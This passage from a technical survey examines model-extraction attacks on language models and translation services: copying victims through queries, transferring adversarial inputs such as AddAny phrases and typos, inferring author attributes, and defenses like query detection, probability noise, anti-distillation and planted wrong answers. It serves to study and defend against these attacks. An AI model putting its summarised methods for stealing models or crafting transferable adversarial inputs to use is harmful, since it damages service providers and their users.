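Nizar and Kobren used their copies of a SQuAD model in a similar way, though the victim was their own model rather than a live service. They started with AddAny, an attack that Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. It adds ten words to the end of a paragraph, then replaces them one at a time with common words or words from the question, keeping whichever replacement most reduces the expected F1 score. Calculating this score requires the probabilities of the possible answers. If the victim returns only its best answer, the attacker can get probabilities from a copy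 instead.

In one example, a paragraph about Warsaw's theaters names the Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre as the best example of "Polish monumental theatre". After the attack added "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main", the model's answer to a question about this changed to "land main".

The original AddAny stops as soon as the model's top answer has no word in common with the correct one. This is often too early for an attack that has to transfer. Suppose the copy now gives "land main" a probability of 35% and the correct answer 34%. The copy is wrong, but only just, and a victim with slightly different weights may still get the question right. Nizar and Kobren therefore continued until none of the k most probable answers contained a word of the correct one:

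max F1(s, s*) = 0, over the k best answers s,

where s* is the correct answer. The correct answer then has to fall well down the copy's list, which leaves more room for differences between copy and victim.

The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 questions. Without an attack, the victim scored 89.9.

| Attack prepared on | Answers that must be wrong | F1 of the copy | F1 of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
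| WIKI copy | Best | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| WIKI copy | k best | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| RANDOM copy | Best | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| RANDOM copy | k best | 3.6 | 52.2 |
| The victim itself | Best | | 5.9 |
| No model (AddSent) | | | 53.2 |

The stricter stopping rule made little difference to the copies but lowered the victim's score by another 24 to 26 points. Attacks did less damage to the victim when they were prepared on the RANDOM copy, which was easier to fool than the other copy but resembled the victim less.

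AddSent, also by Jia and Liang, needs no copy. It rewrites the question as a statement with altered details and a false answer, then adds that statement to the paragraph. The WIKI copy's attack beat AddSent by 10.8 points, even though AddSent could try several sentences on the victim and count only the most damaging one. The two attacks often succeeded on different questions, and using both lowered the victim's F1 to 31.9.

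An attacker with full access to the victim did far more damage than one using only the copy, reducing F1 to 5.9.

### Misspelling words for classifiers

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues carried out the same two steps on BERT classifiers. They trained the four victim models themselves, two to judge reviews and two to sort texts by topic. To make the copies, they sent the victims real reviews or news articles from other datasets. At Google's prices, a query budget of 1x would have cost between $7 and $520.

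Their attack used the copy's gradients to find the words that most affected its prediction, then added typos to those words, such as two swapped letters or a letter replaced by its neighbor on the keyboard. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that the victim misclassified, for this attack with a copy budget of 1x and for the best of three attacks that do not use gradients.

| Attack | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Blogs |
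|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gradients | 48.6 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 64.9 |
| Best without gradients | 27.5 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 52.9 |

The success rates of attacks without gradients also changed with the copy's query budget, so He and colleagues apparently ran those attacks on the copies too. If so, the table shows how much gradients help an attacker who already has a copy, but not how much worse an attacker without one would do. The comparison also leaves out random misspellings, and the victim already misclassified 14.5% of the unaltered Trustpilot reviews.

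Increasing the budget to 5x raised the gradient attack's success rate to 43.3% on Yelp, 53.6% on news and 76.5% on blogs. It did not raise the rate on Trustpilot, where the copy was already almost as accurate as the victim.

Krishna and colleagues had advised copiers to choose the strongest encoder and worry less about matching the victim's. Matching matters more for attacks, because an accurate copy can be a poor guide to the victim's errors. He and colleagues tested copies based on BERT-base against several victims on news. The copies' accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 90.5%, but the transfer rate fell from 47.5% against BERT-base to 27.7% against RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT. When the victim was BERT-base, a copy based on the stronger BERT-large was slightly more accurate than the BERT-base copy, but its attacks transferred only 37.2% of the time.

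### Did the altered inputs keep their meaning?

Michel and colleagues point out that many tests of adversarial attacks count any large change in the output as a failure without checking whether the input still means the same thing. In their example, an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", and a good translator should produce a very different translation.

They proposed measuring both sides. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the share of its quality that the translation loses. An attack succeeds if

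s + d > 1,

which means that it damaged the translation more than the input. If the altered sentence has a similarity of 0.75 and the translation's score falls from 60 to 45, d is 0.25 and the sum is exactly 1, so the attack has achieved nothing.

Gradient-guided replacement with no restriction on the new words failed to meet this standard in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model. For example, it turned the French for "Why do this?" into "building do this?". When Michel and colleagues allowed only misspellings made by swapping or repeating letters, the attack met it in all 12.

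This criticism applies most to Wallace and colleagues' targeted flips. The researchers stopped the search from inserting the English word for the German antonym, or its synonyms, but other edits can also reverse a sentence's meaning, and they did not ask readers to check for this. Some of the transferred flips may therefore have been correct translations of altered sentences. Any competent translator would produce the same flips, which might also explain part of the rate found without an imitation. The published thermometer example is a real error, however, because 22°C is wrong for both 100°F and 102°F.

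A related problem with the nonsense attack is that a person might well read the garbled sentence in the published example as a threat, so translating it as one is not clearly an error. "Going", "bomb" and "the Land" are still legible in it, and on average the attack left about two thirds of the tokens unchanged. The attack could still matter if the garbling hides the threat from a filter on the English text.

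The universal phrases and Nizar and Kobren's added words hold up better because they leave the original text unchanged. Most readers can also recognize the words that He and colleagues misspelled.

### Reaching live translators without an imitation

An attacker does not always need a copy. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took its Google example from a user forum. When "win" was changed to "lost" in "John Biden just win the election", the Chinese translation stayed the same and still meant that he had won.

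Zhang and colleagues used ordinary Chinese–English models to prepare their attacks, and trained those models without output from the services they targeted. They replaced a fifth of the words in each sentence with related words and sent the results to Baidu and Bing. To score the English output without a human translation, they translated it back into Chinese and compared it with the input. The BLEU score fell from 41.8 to between 17 and 20 for Baidu, and from 38.2 to between 15 and 18 for Bing.

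These numbers probably exaggerate the damage. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* that a bad result after two translations does not show which of them went wrong. The model that translated back into Chinese had also been trained on the test sets that the original sentences came from, so it would reproduce those sentences better than altered versions it had never seen, even if Baidu and Bing had translated both perfectly.

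Other attacks worked directly on live services. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) disrupted Google's and Microsoft's systems by changing the underlying characters without changing the visible text, so the objection about meaning does not apply. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes a gradient-free search that found nonsense text that Google, DeepL and Yandex translated wrongly or offensively between Russian and English.

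When building attacks, one ordinary translator is an unreliable substitute for an imitation, at least under a strict test. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) prepared attacks on each of eight public translation models and tried them on the other seven. They judged the attacks by Michel and colleagues' standard, adjusted for differences between languages. When the attacker had no human translations, the attacks met the standard on average in only 2 of the 56 pairings, though about a third of the individual sentences met it. Attacks chosen to work on seven models at once met it on the eighth in four of eight cases. An attacker might therefore get some of the benefit of an imitation by combining several free models.

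Whether copying is worthwhile depends partly on how many attacks someone wants. Seq2Sick, an existing method that Merkhofer and colleagues tested, needed about 313 translations from the target model for each sentence it attacked. The 4.5 million translations behind one English–German imitation would have been enough for about 14,000 such attempts. For a handful of errors, searching the target model directly needs far fewer translations. An imitation makes more sense for an attacker who wants a very large number of errors or wants to keep failed attempts off the company's servers.

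## Could a copy outperform its original or expose private data?

The copies described so far were, at best, about as good as their victims. Later researchers built a copy that worked in languages the victim had never learned, copies that beat their victims on the copier's own kind of text, and copies that helped them guess the age and gender of the people who wrote the victim's training data. In each case, some of the gain came from the victim and some from what the copier already had.

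### An English victim and a multilingual copy

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the random-word attack on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but started the copy from a different encoder. Their victim was RoBERTa-large, an encoder pretrained on English, which they had fine-tuned on MNLI themselves. The copy started from XLM-R, a similar encoder pretrained on over 100 languages. They sent the victim about 392,000 pairs of gibberish English sentences and received only its predicted labels, without probabilities.

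They then tested the copy on XNLI, which has human-translated test pairs in 15 languages. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu | Average without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R copy, gibberish only | 77.0 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 67.4 |
| The same copy, then 1% of the real data | 82.9 | 78.8 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
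| The same copy, then 5% of the real data | 86.2 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R trained on all the real data | 89.1 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 80.3 |

The copy scored well above chance in every language, so it had learned to do the task in Urdu and Swahili without labeled examples in either. It also beat an older type of network, trained on all the real English data, in 14 of the 15 languages.

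The copy's ability to handle extra languages came from XLM-R. During pretraining, XLM-R learns to represent sentences in different languages in similar ways, so a classification head trained on English also works fairly well on the others. The figures fit this explanation. The copy scored 9.6 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, and the XLM-R model trained on real data scored 8.8 points lower. The copy, which was trained on gibberish, scored about 12 points below that model in English and 13 points below it in the other languages, so the gibberish weakened its performance on the task but hardly affected how well it transferred to other languages.

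Using a multilingual encoder lowered the copy's score. On the English development set, the XLM-R copy scored 78.6%, compared with 84.3% for a copy that started from RoBERTa-large. The XLM-R copy's error rate was more than a third higher, although Keskar and colleagues write that the multilingual encoder does not appreciably reduce performance.

They also write that the copy generalizes to other languages "far better than the victim", but they don't report the victim's scores in those languages. The claim is very likely true of a victim pretrained only on English. A more demanding comparison would have been to translate the foreign sentences into English and send them to the victim, which a customer could do without copying the model.

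The value of the gibberish is harder to judge once the copier has some real data. Five percent of MNLI is about 20,000 labeled pairs, and adding them raised the copy's English score by 9 points. But the paper has no result for XLM-R trained on those pairs alone. Krishna and colleagues had found that BERT trained on a tenth of the real MNLI data beat every copy they made with random queries, so the real pairs may account for most of the copy's score here too.

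When Keskar and colleagues drew the random words from COVID-19 papers, in which "influenza", "RNA" and "respiratory" were common, instead of from Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 78.6% to chance. They conclude that the queries don't have to make sense but must resemble the victim's domain reasonably well.

### Learning from the victim on the copier's own texts

A company that wants to copy a sentiment classifier may want to use the copy on thousands of its own unlabeled financial reports rather than on film reviews. In *Student Surpasses Teacher* (earlier titled *Beyond Model Extraction*), Xu, He and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when such a company sends its own texts to a general service and trains a model on the answers.

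The researchers first tested imitation on victim models they had trained themselves. They trained two sentiment classifiers, one based on BERT and one on RoBERTa, on 25,000 long film reviews, and two German–English translators of different sizes on WMT14. They then trained the imitation models on the victims' outputs for shorter film reviews, financial texts, legal texts and translations of the Koran. The sentiment scores below are accuracy in percent, and the translation scores are BLEU.

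| Model | Short film reviews | Financial sentiment | Legal translation | Koran translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim 1 | 87.9 | 74.9 | 23.3 | 9.8 |
| Victim 2 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| Imitation of victim 1 | 90.1 | 83.6 | 23.8 | 10.0 |
| Imitation of victim 2 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Imitation of both | 91.6 | 90.5 | 25.7 | 10.5 |
| Trained on human labels or translations | 91.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 19.5 |

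All but one of Xu and colleagues' imitations beat the model it had learned from. On the Koran, the imitation of victim 2 scored 10.30 and the victim scored 10.33, although they write that all their imitations won. They also call it surprising that, on short film reviews, the imitation of both victims beat a model trained on human labels. The margin was 0.08 points, or one or two of the 1,821 test sentences.

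The gain on financial texts was much larger, probably because many of the teacher's errors were inconsistent. A student can correct such errors without ever being given the correct answers. Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews labels eight of ten sentences about rising profits as positive, but mislabels the other two because of a distracting word. A student trained on all ten can learn that rising profits are usually positive and label those two correctly. If the teacher had labelled all ten negative, the student would have learned the error.

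To imitate two victims at once, the researchers put every text into the training set twice, once with each victim's answer. In symbols, the imitation hₐ minimizes the average loss

(1/K) Σₖ E[ L( hₐ(x), hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) ) ],

where hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th of K victims and E is the average over the copier's texts. Errors that only one victim makes then compete with the other victim's correct answers. This works best when the victims are good and make different errors. Companies that build strong systems on separate private data provide both conditions without meaning to.

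Another experiment split the film reviews into four parts and trained a weaker victim on each. On short reviews, an imitation of all four scored 89.2%, compared with 88.6% for an imitation of one victim trained on all the data. On legal translation, the same approach reached 23.0 BLEU, below both the full victim (23.3) and its imitation (23.8). Xu and colleagues did not report how well the victims' combined answers would have scored on the test texts, so it is unclear how much training a new model added.

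### The domain-adaptation bound

Xu and colleagues support their approach with a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classification. Let h(x) be the correct label of a text x, and let hᵥ and hₐ be the victim and the imitation. Let S be the victim's home domain, such as film reviews, and T the copier's domain, such as financial texts. Then

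E_T |h − hₐ| ≤ E_S |h − hᵥ| + 2d(S, T) + min( E_S |hᵥ − hₐ|, E_T |hᵥ − hₐ| ),

where E_S and E_T are averages over texts from the two domains. In words, the imitation's error rate on the new domain is at most the victim's error rate at home, plus twice the distance between the domains, plus the rate at which imitation and victim disagree, measured in whichever domain makes it smaller. The distance d is the total variation. To find it, one looks for the set of texts whose probability differs most between the two domains, and takes that difference.

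Training the imitation lowers the third term, so Xu and colleagues correctly describe their attack as optimizing an upper bound on the imitation's error. But minimizing this bound doesn't guarantee that the imitation will outperform the victim. A perfect copy always agrees with the victim, which makes the third term zero and the bound as low as it can be for that victim. It also makes all the victim's errors, so it performs no better. The successful imitations outperformed their victims by disagreeing with them, which raises the bound. The formula also omits the victim's error rate on the new domain, so it can't be used to compare the two models there.

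The ceiling is also usually too high to be useful. Suppose a simple rule recognizes 95% of film reviews and wrongly accepts only 5% of financial texts. Then d is at least 0.9. If the victim is wrong on 10% of film reviews and the imitation disagrees with it on 10% of texts, the ceiling is at least 0.1 + 2(0.9) + 0.1 = 2.0, but an error rate can never exceed 1. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), the survey from which Xu and colleagues took the formula, warns that this distance tends to be very large. Ben-David and colleagues add that nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample of arbitrary data. They introduced it mainly as a starting point, then replaced it with a smaller distance that counts only differences relevant to the kind of classifier in use.

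### Google, IBM and Bing

The researchers then ran the attack on live services from Google and IBM for sentiment, and from Google and Bing for German–English translation. The costs are the researchers' estimates, and the scores are again accuracy in percent for sentiment and BLEU for translation.

| Test | Service | Cost | Service's score | Imitation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Google | $5 | 84.6 | 88.3 |
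| | IBM | Free | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| | Both | $5 | | 89.8 |
| Financial sentiment | Google | Free | 68.4 | 83.9 |
| | IBM | Free | 58.7 | 85.0 |
| | Both | Free | | 89.8 |
| Legal translation | Google | $6,822 | 30.4 | 32.0 |
| | Bing | $3,396 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| | Both | $10,218 | | 34.9 |
| Koran translation | Google | $1,211 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| | Bing | $590 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| | Both | $1,801 | | 15.3 |

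Each of the eight imitations trained on a single service outperformed that service. Training on two services improved the results further, except on legal texts. There, Bing scored almost four points higher than Google, and adding Google's translations made the imitation slightly worse.

The largest gain, 26 points over IBM on financial texts, should be treated with some caution. Google's service returns a sentiment score rather than a positive or negative label, and the paper does not explain how the researchers converted the services' scores into labels. If a service rated many financial sentences as neutral, it may have lost points for answers that were not really wrong, while the imitation always had to choose positive or negative. The paper also leaves out the share of positive sentences in the test, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing the two services were.

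The translation imitations started from mBART, a network pretrained on many languages, so some of their gain may have come from that pretraining. Pretraining probably does not explain all of the gain, since most of the imitations of local translators also outperformed their originals, and those imitations started from random weights.

Whether the attack saved money depended on the task. Xu and colleagues estimate that human workers would charge five cents to label a text and 80 cents to translate a sentence. (The paper has "0.05 cents" for the first figure, but its totals require five.) Hiring people to translate the two million legal sentences would have cost $1.6 million, more than 150 times as much as buying translations from both services. For financial sentiment, however, labeling every text by hand would have cost $98.40. A model trained on human labels was right 97.7% of the time,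 eight percentage points more than the model that imitated Google and IBM, so a company that could spend $100 would have had little reason to copy the services.

### Winning away from the victim's home

It is easier for an imitation to beat its victim on financial texts than on film reviews. The local victims had never trained on financial texts, while the imitations had trained on 1,413 of them. The victim's owner could probably improve it about as much by collecting similar texts and training the model on its own answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that imitations had not outperformed their victims in the same domain. They did not test their own imitations on the long film reviews that the victims had learned from.

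Imitation improved on the victims by less than training on human data did. On financial sentiment, imitating both local victims closed 59% of the gap between the better victim and the model trained on human labels. On legal translation, it closed only 10% of the gap, raising the score from 24.3 to 25.7, compared with 38.5 for the model trained on human translations.

A provider could still lose business to such a model. Google and IBM sold their services for general use, not just for film reviews, and customers care about how well a service handles their own texts. A competitor with a better model for finance can win customers in finance, even if the original remains better at everything else.

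A copy can occasionally outperform its original by a small margin in the original's own domain. In *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, an earlier version of *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2021) trained a victim model on half of a set of Trustpilot reviews and queried it with the other half. The copy scored 86.5% and the victim 85.5%. They suggest that soft labels make training more stable. The copier had real reviews from exactly the victim's domain, which an outsider would seldom have.

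### Guessing who wrote the text

That study's main purpose was to find out whether a copy could reveal private facts about the victim's training data. People's writing often contains clues to their age or gender, and a classifier trained on their reviews may learn these clues along with the ones it needs for its task. Lyu and colleagues suspected that some of this information passes through the API into a copy.

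Their attacker can query the API and download the public BERT. The attacker also has some texts whose authors' age and gender are known, and the text of a review or post from the victim's training data, but not the private facts about its author. The attack, called attribute inference, has four steps:

1. The attacker copies the victim in the usual way.
2. The attacker runs the texts with known authors through the copy and saves the vector its encoder produces for each.
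3. The attacker trains a small network to predict the private attribute from the vector.
4. The attacker runs the target text through the copy and gives its vector to the small network, which guesses the attribute.

The attacker needs a copy because the API returns only labels and probabilities, not vectors. In the main experiments, both the victims and the copies were BERT-base models. The researchers trained the victims themselves so they could check the guesses against the real training data.

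*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) later gave a fuller set of results. The attacker tried to guess age group and gender for Trustpilot reviews and blog posts, and which of five frequently mentioned people appeared in news articles. The papers report "empirical privacy", which is 100 minus the attacker's score, but the table shows the attacker's score itself, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack. The copier used news articles to query the news classifier and Amazon reviews to query the other two.

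| Basis of the guess | People in news (F1) | Blog authors (accuracy) | Trustpilot authors (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 50.1 | 50.4 | 61.9 |
| Public BERT, not fine-tuned | 30.6 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Copy, query budget 0.1x | 86.1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Copy, query budget 1x | 84.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| Copy, query budget 5x | 82.1 | 65.6 | 63.2 |

The copies did better than both baselines on every dataset, but by widely varying margins. On Trustpilot, the copy with a 1x budget was right about the author's age group or gender 64.0% of the time, two percentage points better than always guessing the most common answer.

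He and colleagues describe the attack on the news data as 3.57 to 4.97 times as effective as the baselines, based on ratios of privacy scores. The attacker's own F1 was 86, about 1.7 times the 50 achieved by guessing the most common value. It is also unclear how private this information was. The papers define the attacker's input as the non-sensitive part of a record, but they do not describe removing the five people's names from the articles. If the names were still there, anyone with the article could have read them.

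### Did the information come from the victim?

The experiments do not establish that the copies revealed anything specific to the victim's training data. The attacker already has the text and guesses something about its author, and a classifier built without access to the victim might make the same guess. To show a leak from the training data, the researchers would have had to compare texts the victim had trained on with similar texts it had not, but they report results only for the first group.

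The main control used by He and colleagues, the public BERT, was probably too weak. On Trustpilot it did much worse than always giving the most common answer, which suggests that the small network trained on BERT's vectors had not learned properly. They trained this network for only three passes, at a learning rate better suited to adjusting an already trained BERT. A fairer control would have been a BERT model that the attacker fine-tuned on the same task without the victim's answers.

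The quality of the copy also made surprisingly little difference to how well the attacker could guess private attributes. With a 0.1x budget, the copy of the blog classifier put only 36.8% of posts under the right topic, compared with 88.2% at 1x, but the attacker's success in guessing the bloggers' attributes was almost the same, at 65.0% and 65.7%. On news, the attacker scored higher with the worse copy. If the private information came mainly from the victim model, a copy that had learned so little from it should have revealed less.

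He and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the victim's probabilities so much that a 1x copy of the blog classifier fell to 48.3% accuracy. The attacker still guessed the bloggers' attributes with 65.6% accuracy. They treat this as a failure to protect privacy. Another possible explanation is that much of the information was already in the text, and almost any fine-tuning made BERT's vectors easier for the small network to use.

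There is some evidence that the victim's replies affected the attacker's success. The attacker's F1 on news fell from 84.2 to 77.5 when the victim returned only hard labels, and rose to 88.7 when it returned more evenly spread probabilities. On Trustpilot, accuracy was 62.4% with hard labels, 63.1% with ordinary probabilities and 66.8% with more evenly spread ones. (The 63.1% figure is lower than the one in the table because it corresponds to a copy made with news queries.) More detailed replies may carry some private information, although they could also just train the encoder to produce more informative vectors.

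The attack became weaker when the victim and the copy used different networks. He and colleagues tried five other victims on Trustpilot, always with BERT-base as the copy. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 63.4% for BERT-large down to 61.9% for XLNet-base. They call the resulting leakage "still severe", but an attacker who always guessed the most common answer would also have scored 61.9%.

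## Could providers stop the copying, or prove it had happened?

A defense against copying has to leave the service useful for everyone else. Krishna and colleagues add that copiers should not notice it and that, ideally, the provider should not have to retrain the model. They tested two defenses designed to meet these conditions, one that recognizes nonsense queries and one that leaves evidence in the copy. Other researchers tried to make the service's answers less useful for training a copy.

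### Recognizing nonsense queries

Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real queries from fake ones. The real examples came from the victim's training and development data, and the fakes were WIKI queries. The classifier used the vector from the victim's last layer and the raw scores that the victim turns into probabilities. When the classifier flagged a query as fake, the API would return a random answer, so a copy could learn nothing from it. The table shows the percentage of queries the classifier classified correctly.

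| Task | WIKI fakes | RANDOM fakes | Real text with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| SQuAD | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The classifier recognized RANDOM queries even though it was trained only on WIKI ones. It relied mostly on the vector. With the raw scores alone, its accuracy on WIKI fakes fell to 90.7% for MNLI and 81.5% for SQuAD, presumably because the victim models' confidence was often as high on nonsense as on real text.

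These figures look less impressive for a working service, because half the queries in the main test were fake and the real share would be far smaller. If one query in 1,000 were fake and the classifier misclassified 0.7% of each kind, it would flag about seven genuine queries for every fake one, and the customers who sent them would get random answers.

The legitimate queries in the test also came from the same datasets as the victim's training data. Real customers send headlines, lists of product names, badly transcribed speech and documents on subjects the model has never seen, and a detector of unusual text may flag all of these. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for tasks where copiers cannot easily collect real queries, such as question answering, sentence pairs and translation from languages with little data. The translation example is doubtful, since Wallace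 and colleagues found about two million Nepali sentences on public web pages.

The defense has no basis when a copier sends real text. The imitators of Google, Bing and Systran sent ordinary sentences, like those that customers normally send to a translation service.

A victim model can also learn to reject nonsense queries itself. Krishna and colleagues trained one on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions that had also hampered Nizar and Kobren's copying. It returned no answer to 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries. On real, answerable questions, the RANDOM copy scored 26.6 F1 and the WIKI copy 67.6, compared with 82.1 for the victim. But a copier can see and discard the refusals, although collecting the same number of actual answers would then take about five times as many WIKI queries or 36 times as many RANDOM ones.

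Other detectors look at an account's whole history. PRADA (2019) looks for irregularities in the distribution of an account's queries, and SEAT (2021) looks for pairs of very similar queries. Such pairs are common when a copier gradually builds up queries from a few examples, as Pang, Qi and colleagues explain in *ModelShield* (2024), but neither Krishna and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues built their queries that way. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that both detectors assume an account is either entirely honest or contains a complete copying attempt, whereas real traffic may mix a copier's queries with ordinary requests, possibly from several users.

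### Blurring the probabilities

A provider can instead answer every query but change the probabilities. He and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the BERT classifiers that they had attacked with misspellings. The first, softening, divides the victim's raw scores zᵢ by a "temperature" τ before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / ( exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(zₘ/τ) ).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature of zero leaves only a hard label. The most likely class stays the same, so customers who need only the label are unaffected.

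Softening the probabilities mostly helped the copier. At a temperature of 5, the copies' accuracy was unchanged on Trustpilot reviews, 0.4 points higher on Yelp reviews and news, and 1.5 points lower on blogs. Attacks prepared on the copies transferred more often on all four datasets. The more even probabilities probably gave the copies more information about the classes the original model did not predict.

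He and colleagues also added random noise to the probabilities. Mild noise made little difference to the victims or, except on blogs, to the copies. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with the strongest noise they tried.

| Dataset | Victim without noise | Its copy | Victim with strong noise | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 82.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 94.1 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
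| News | 94.5 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| Blogs | 97.1 | 88.2 | 62.2 | 81.8 |

With strong noise, every copy was 5 to 20 points more accurate than the service it had learned from. He et al. call this surprising and suggest the noisy probabilities still contained useful information. This is probably because noise does more harm to someone who needs one answer than to someone who learns from thousands.

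Suppose a classifier assigns a review a 0.9 probability of being positive and a 0.1 probability of being negative, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. The noise will reverse the verdict about 13% of the time, and a customer can't tell when. A copier who trains on 100 similar reviews gets the same underlying gap of 0.8 between the two classes each time, with different noise. Averaging over the 100 reviews cuts the noise in that gap to about a tenth, which makes the right answer clear.

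Strong noise roughly halved the success rate of attacks prepared on the copies, for example from 48.6% to 28.3% on Trustpilot. The lower figure is below the noisy victim model's 36.8% error rate on unaltered reviews, so He and colleagues apparently tested the attacks on the victim model without noise. A customer of the noisy service would have seen many more errors, with or without an attack.

### Choosing translations that mislead

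Translation services return no probabilities to blur, but they can choose between many acceptable translations of a sentence. Wallace and colleagues used this to return translations that still serve a reader well but harm a model trained on them.

When a copy trains on a sentence x and its translation y, it calculates the gradient

g = ∇_θ L(x, y),

where θ stands for the copy's current parameters. The gradient determines how training will change each parameter. A different translation ỹ produces a different gradient, g̃. The defense looks for a translation whose gradient points in as different a direction as possible, which means making the cosine of the angle between them,

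g · g̃ / ( |g| |g̃| ),

as small as possible. The search has five steps:

1. The service translates the sentence as usual, which gives y.
2. It generates 100 alternatives, 40 with two kinds of beam search and 60 with three kinds of random sampling.
3. It compares each alternative with y and discards those with a BLEU score below a set threshold. Wallace and colleagues tried thresholds of 70, 80 and 90.
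4. It calculates the gradients for y and for the remaining alternatives. The provider cannot see the copier's parameters, so it uses ten versions of a translation model, saved at different stages of training.
5. It returns the alternative whose gradient is at the greatest angle to g. If no alternative passed the threshold, or if the angle is smaller than average, it returns y.

Here is an invented case with only two parameters. The original translation has the gradient (1, 0).

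| Alternative | BLEU against the original | Gradient | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 37° |
| B | 74 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 53° |
| C | 55 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 127° |

Alternative C would push the copy backward, but it differs too much from the original translation to pass a threshold of 70, so the service returns B. Training on B still moves the copy partly in the right direction, so the defense slows and diverts the learning but does not reverse it.

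In a published example, the original translation was "other places in the country had similar rooms". One alternative harmlessly replaced "places" with "sites". Another began with "another place", which changed the plural to a singular, so the customer would have received a small mistake.

Wallace and colleagues tested the defense on their own German–English model. At one setting, it lowered that model's score from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU and the imitation's from 34.5 to 32.7, so the original's lead grew from 0.1 points to 1.1. Running a worse translator instead would have lowered both scores equally.

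The table shows how the defense affected the similarity between imitation and victim, and the share of nonsense attacks that transferred from one to the other.

| BLEU threshold | Inter-system BLEU | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Copying raised the attacker's success rate by 26.5 points from a rough baseline of 11.5%, and the strongest defense removed 11 of those points. With that defense, the imitation's wording was less similar to the victim's than an independently trained model's was (that model's inter-system BLEU with the victim was 62.1). Attacks still transferred from the imitation at more than twice the baseline rate, so two translation models can apparently share weaknesses even when their wording differs.

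The defense requires a lot of computation because, for each sentence, the service has to produce 100 extra translations and calculate gradients for those that pass the threshold. Wallace and colleagues did not test the defense against a copier who used a different network, used different sentences, or knew about it.

### The same trade in newer models

Researchers now call this approach anti-distillation and apply it to large language models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the goal as two conditions:

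Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ and Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε,

where S and S′ are students trained on the ordinary and altered outputs, and T and T′ are the teacher before and after the change. The student should lose a lot of accuracy (more than δ) and the teacher very little (at most ε).

Antidistillation sampling resembles the method of Wallace and colleagues. It uses the gradient of a stand-in student to find words that would harm a student's training, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%, to below its level before any distillation. Making the teacher's word choices more random lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount but hardly affected the student. The outputs of antidistillation sampling often contained noisy fragments.

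In both cases the copier lost about twice as much as the provider, although the measures are too different for a close comparison. Few companies would accept a 20% loss of accuracy for all their customers to guard against a few copiers.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out that most tests also assume the copier trains on the outputs unchanged. Its defense alters the style of the model's reasoning, and models trained on the altered text still did worse after a paraphrasing program had reworded it. Such results are hard to compare because studies differ in their models, query budgets and assumptions, so Liu (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, built a common test with six ways of copying and ten defenses. It includes copiers who paraphrase the outputs before training, or translate them into another language and back.

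### Planting wrong answers

Krishna and colleagues' second defense was meant to help a provider prove copying that it could not stop. The provider gives a wrong answer to 0.1% of queries, chosen at random, and records each of those queries with its wrong answer. Neural networks can memorize odd examples, so a copy may later repeat these wrong answers, while an independently trained model probably would not.

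For MNLI, they rearranged the probabilities so that a wrong label had the highest one. For SQuAD, they returned a single word that had little or nothing in common with the real answer. At a query budget of 1x, they planted about 393 wrong answers for MNLI and 88 for SQuAD. The table shows how often the copies repeated these answers and how well the copies did on real test data. Scores are percent accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

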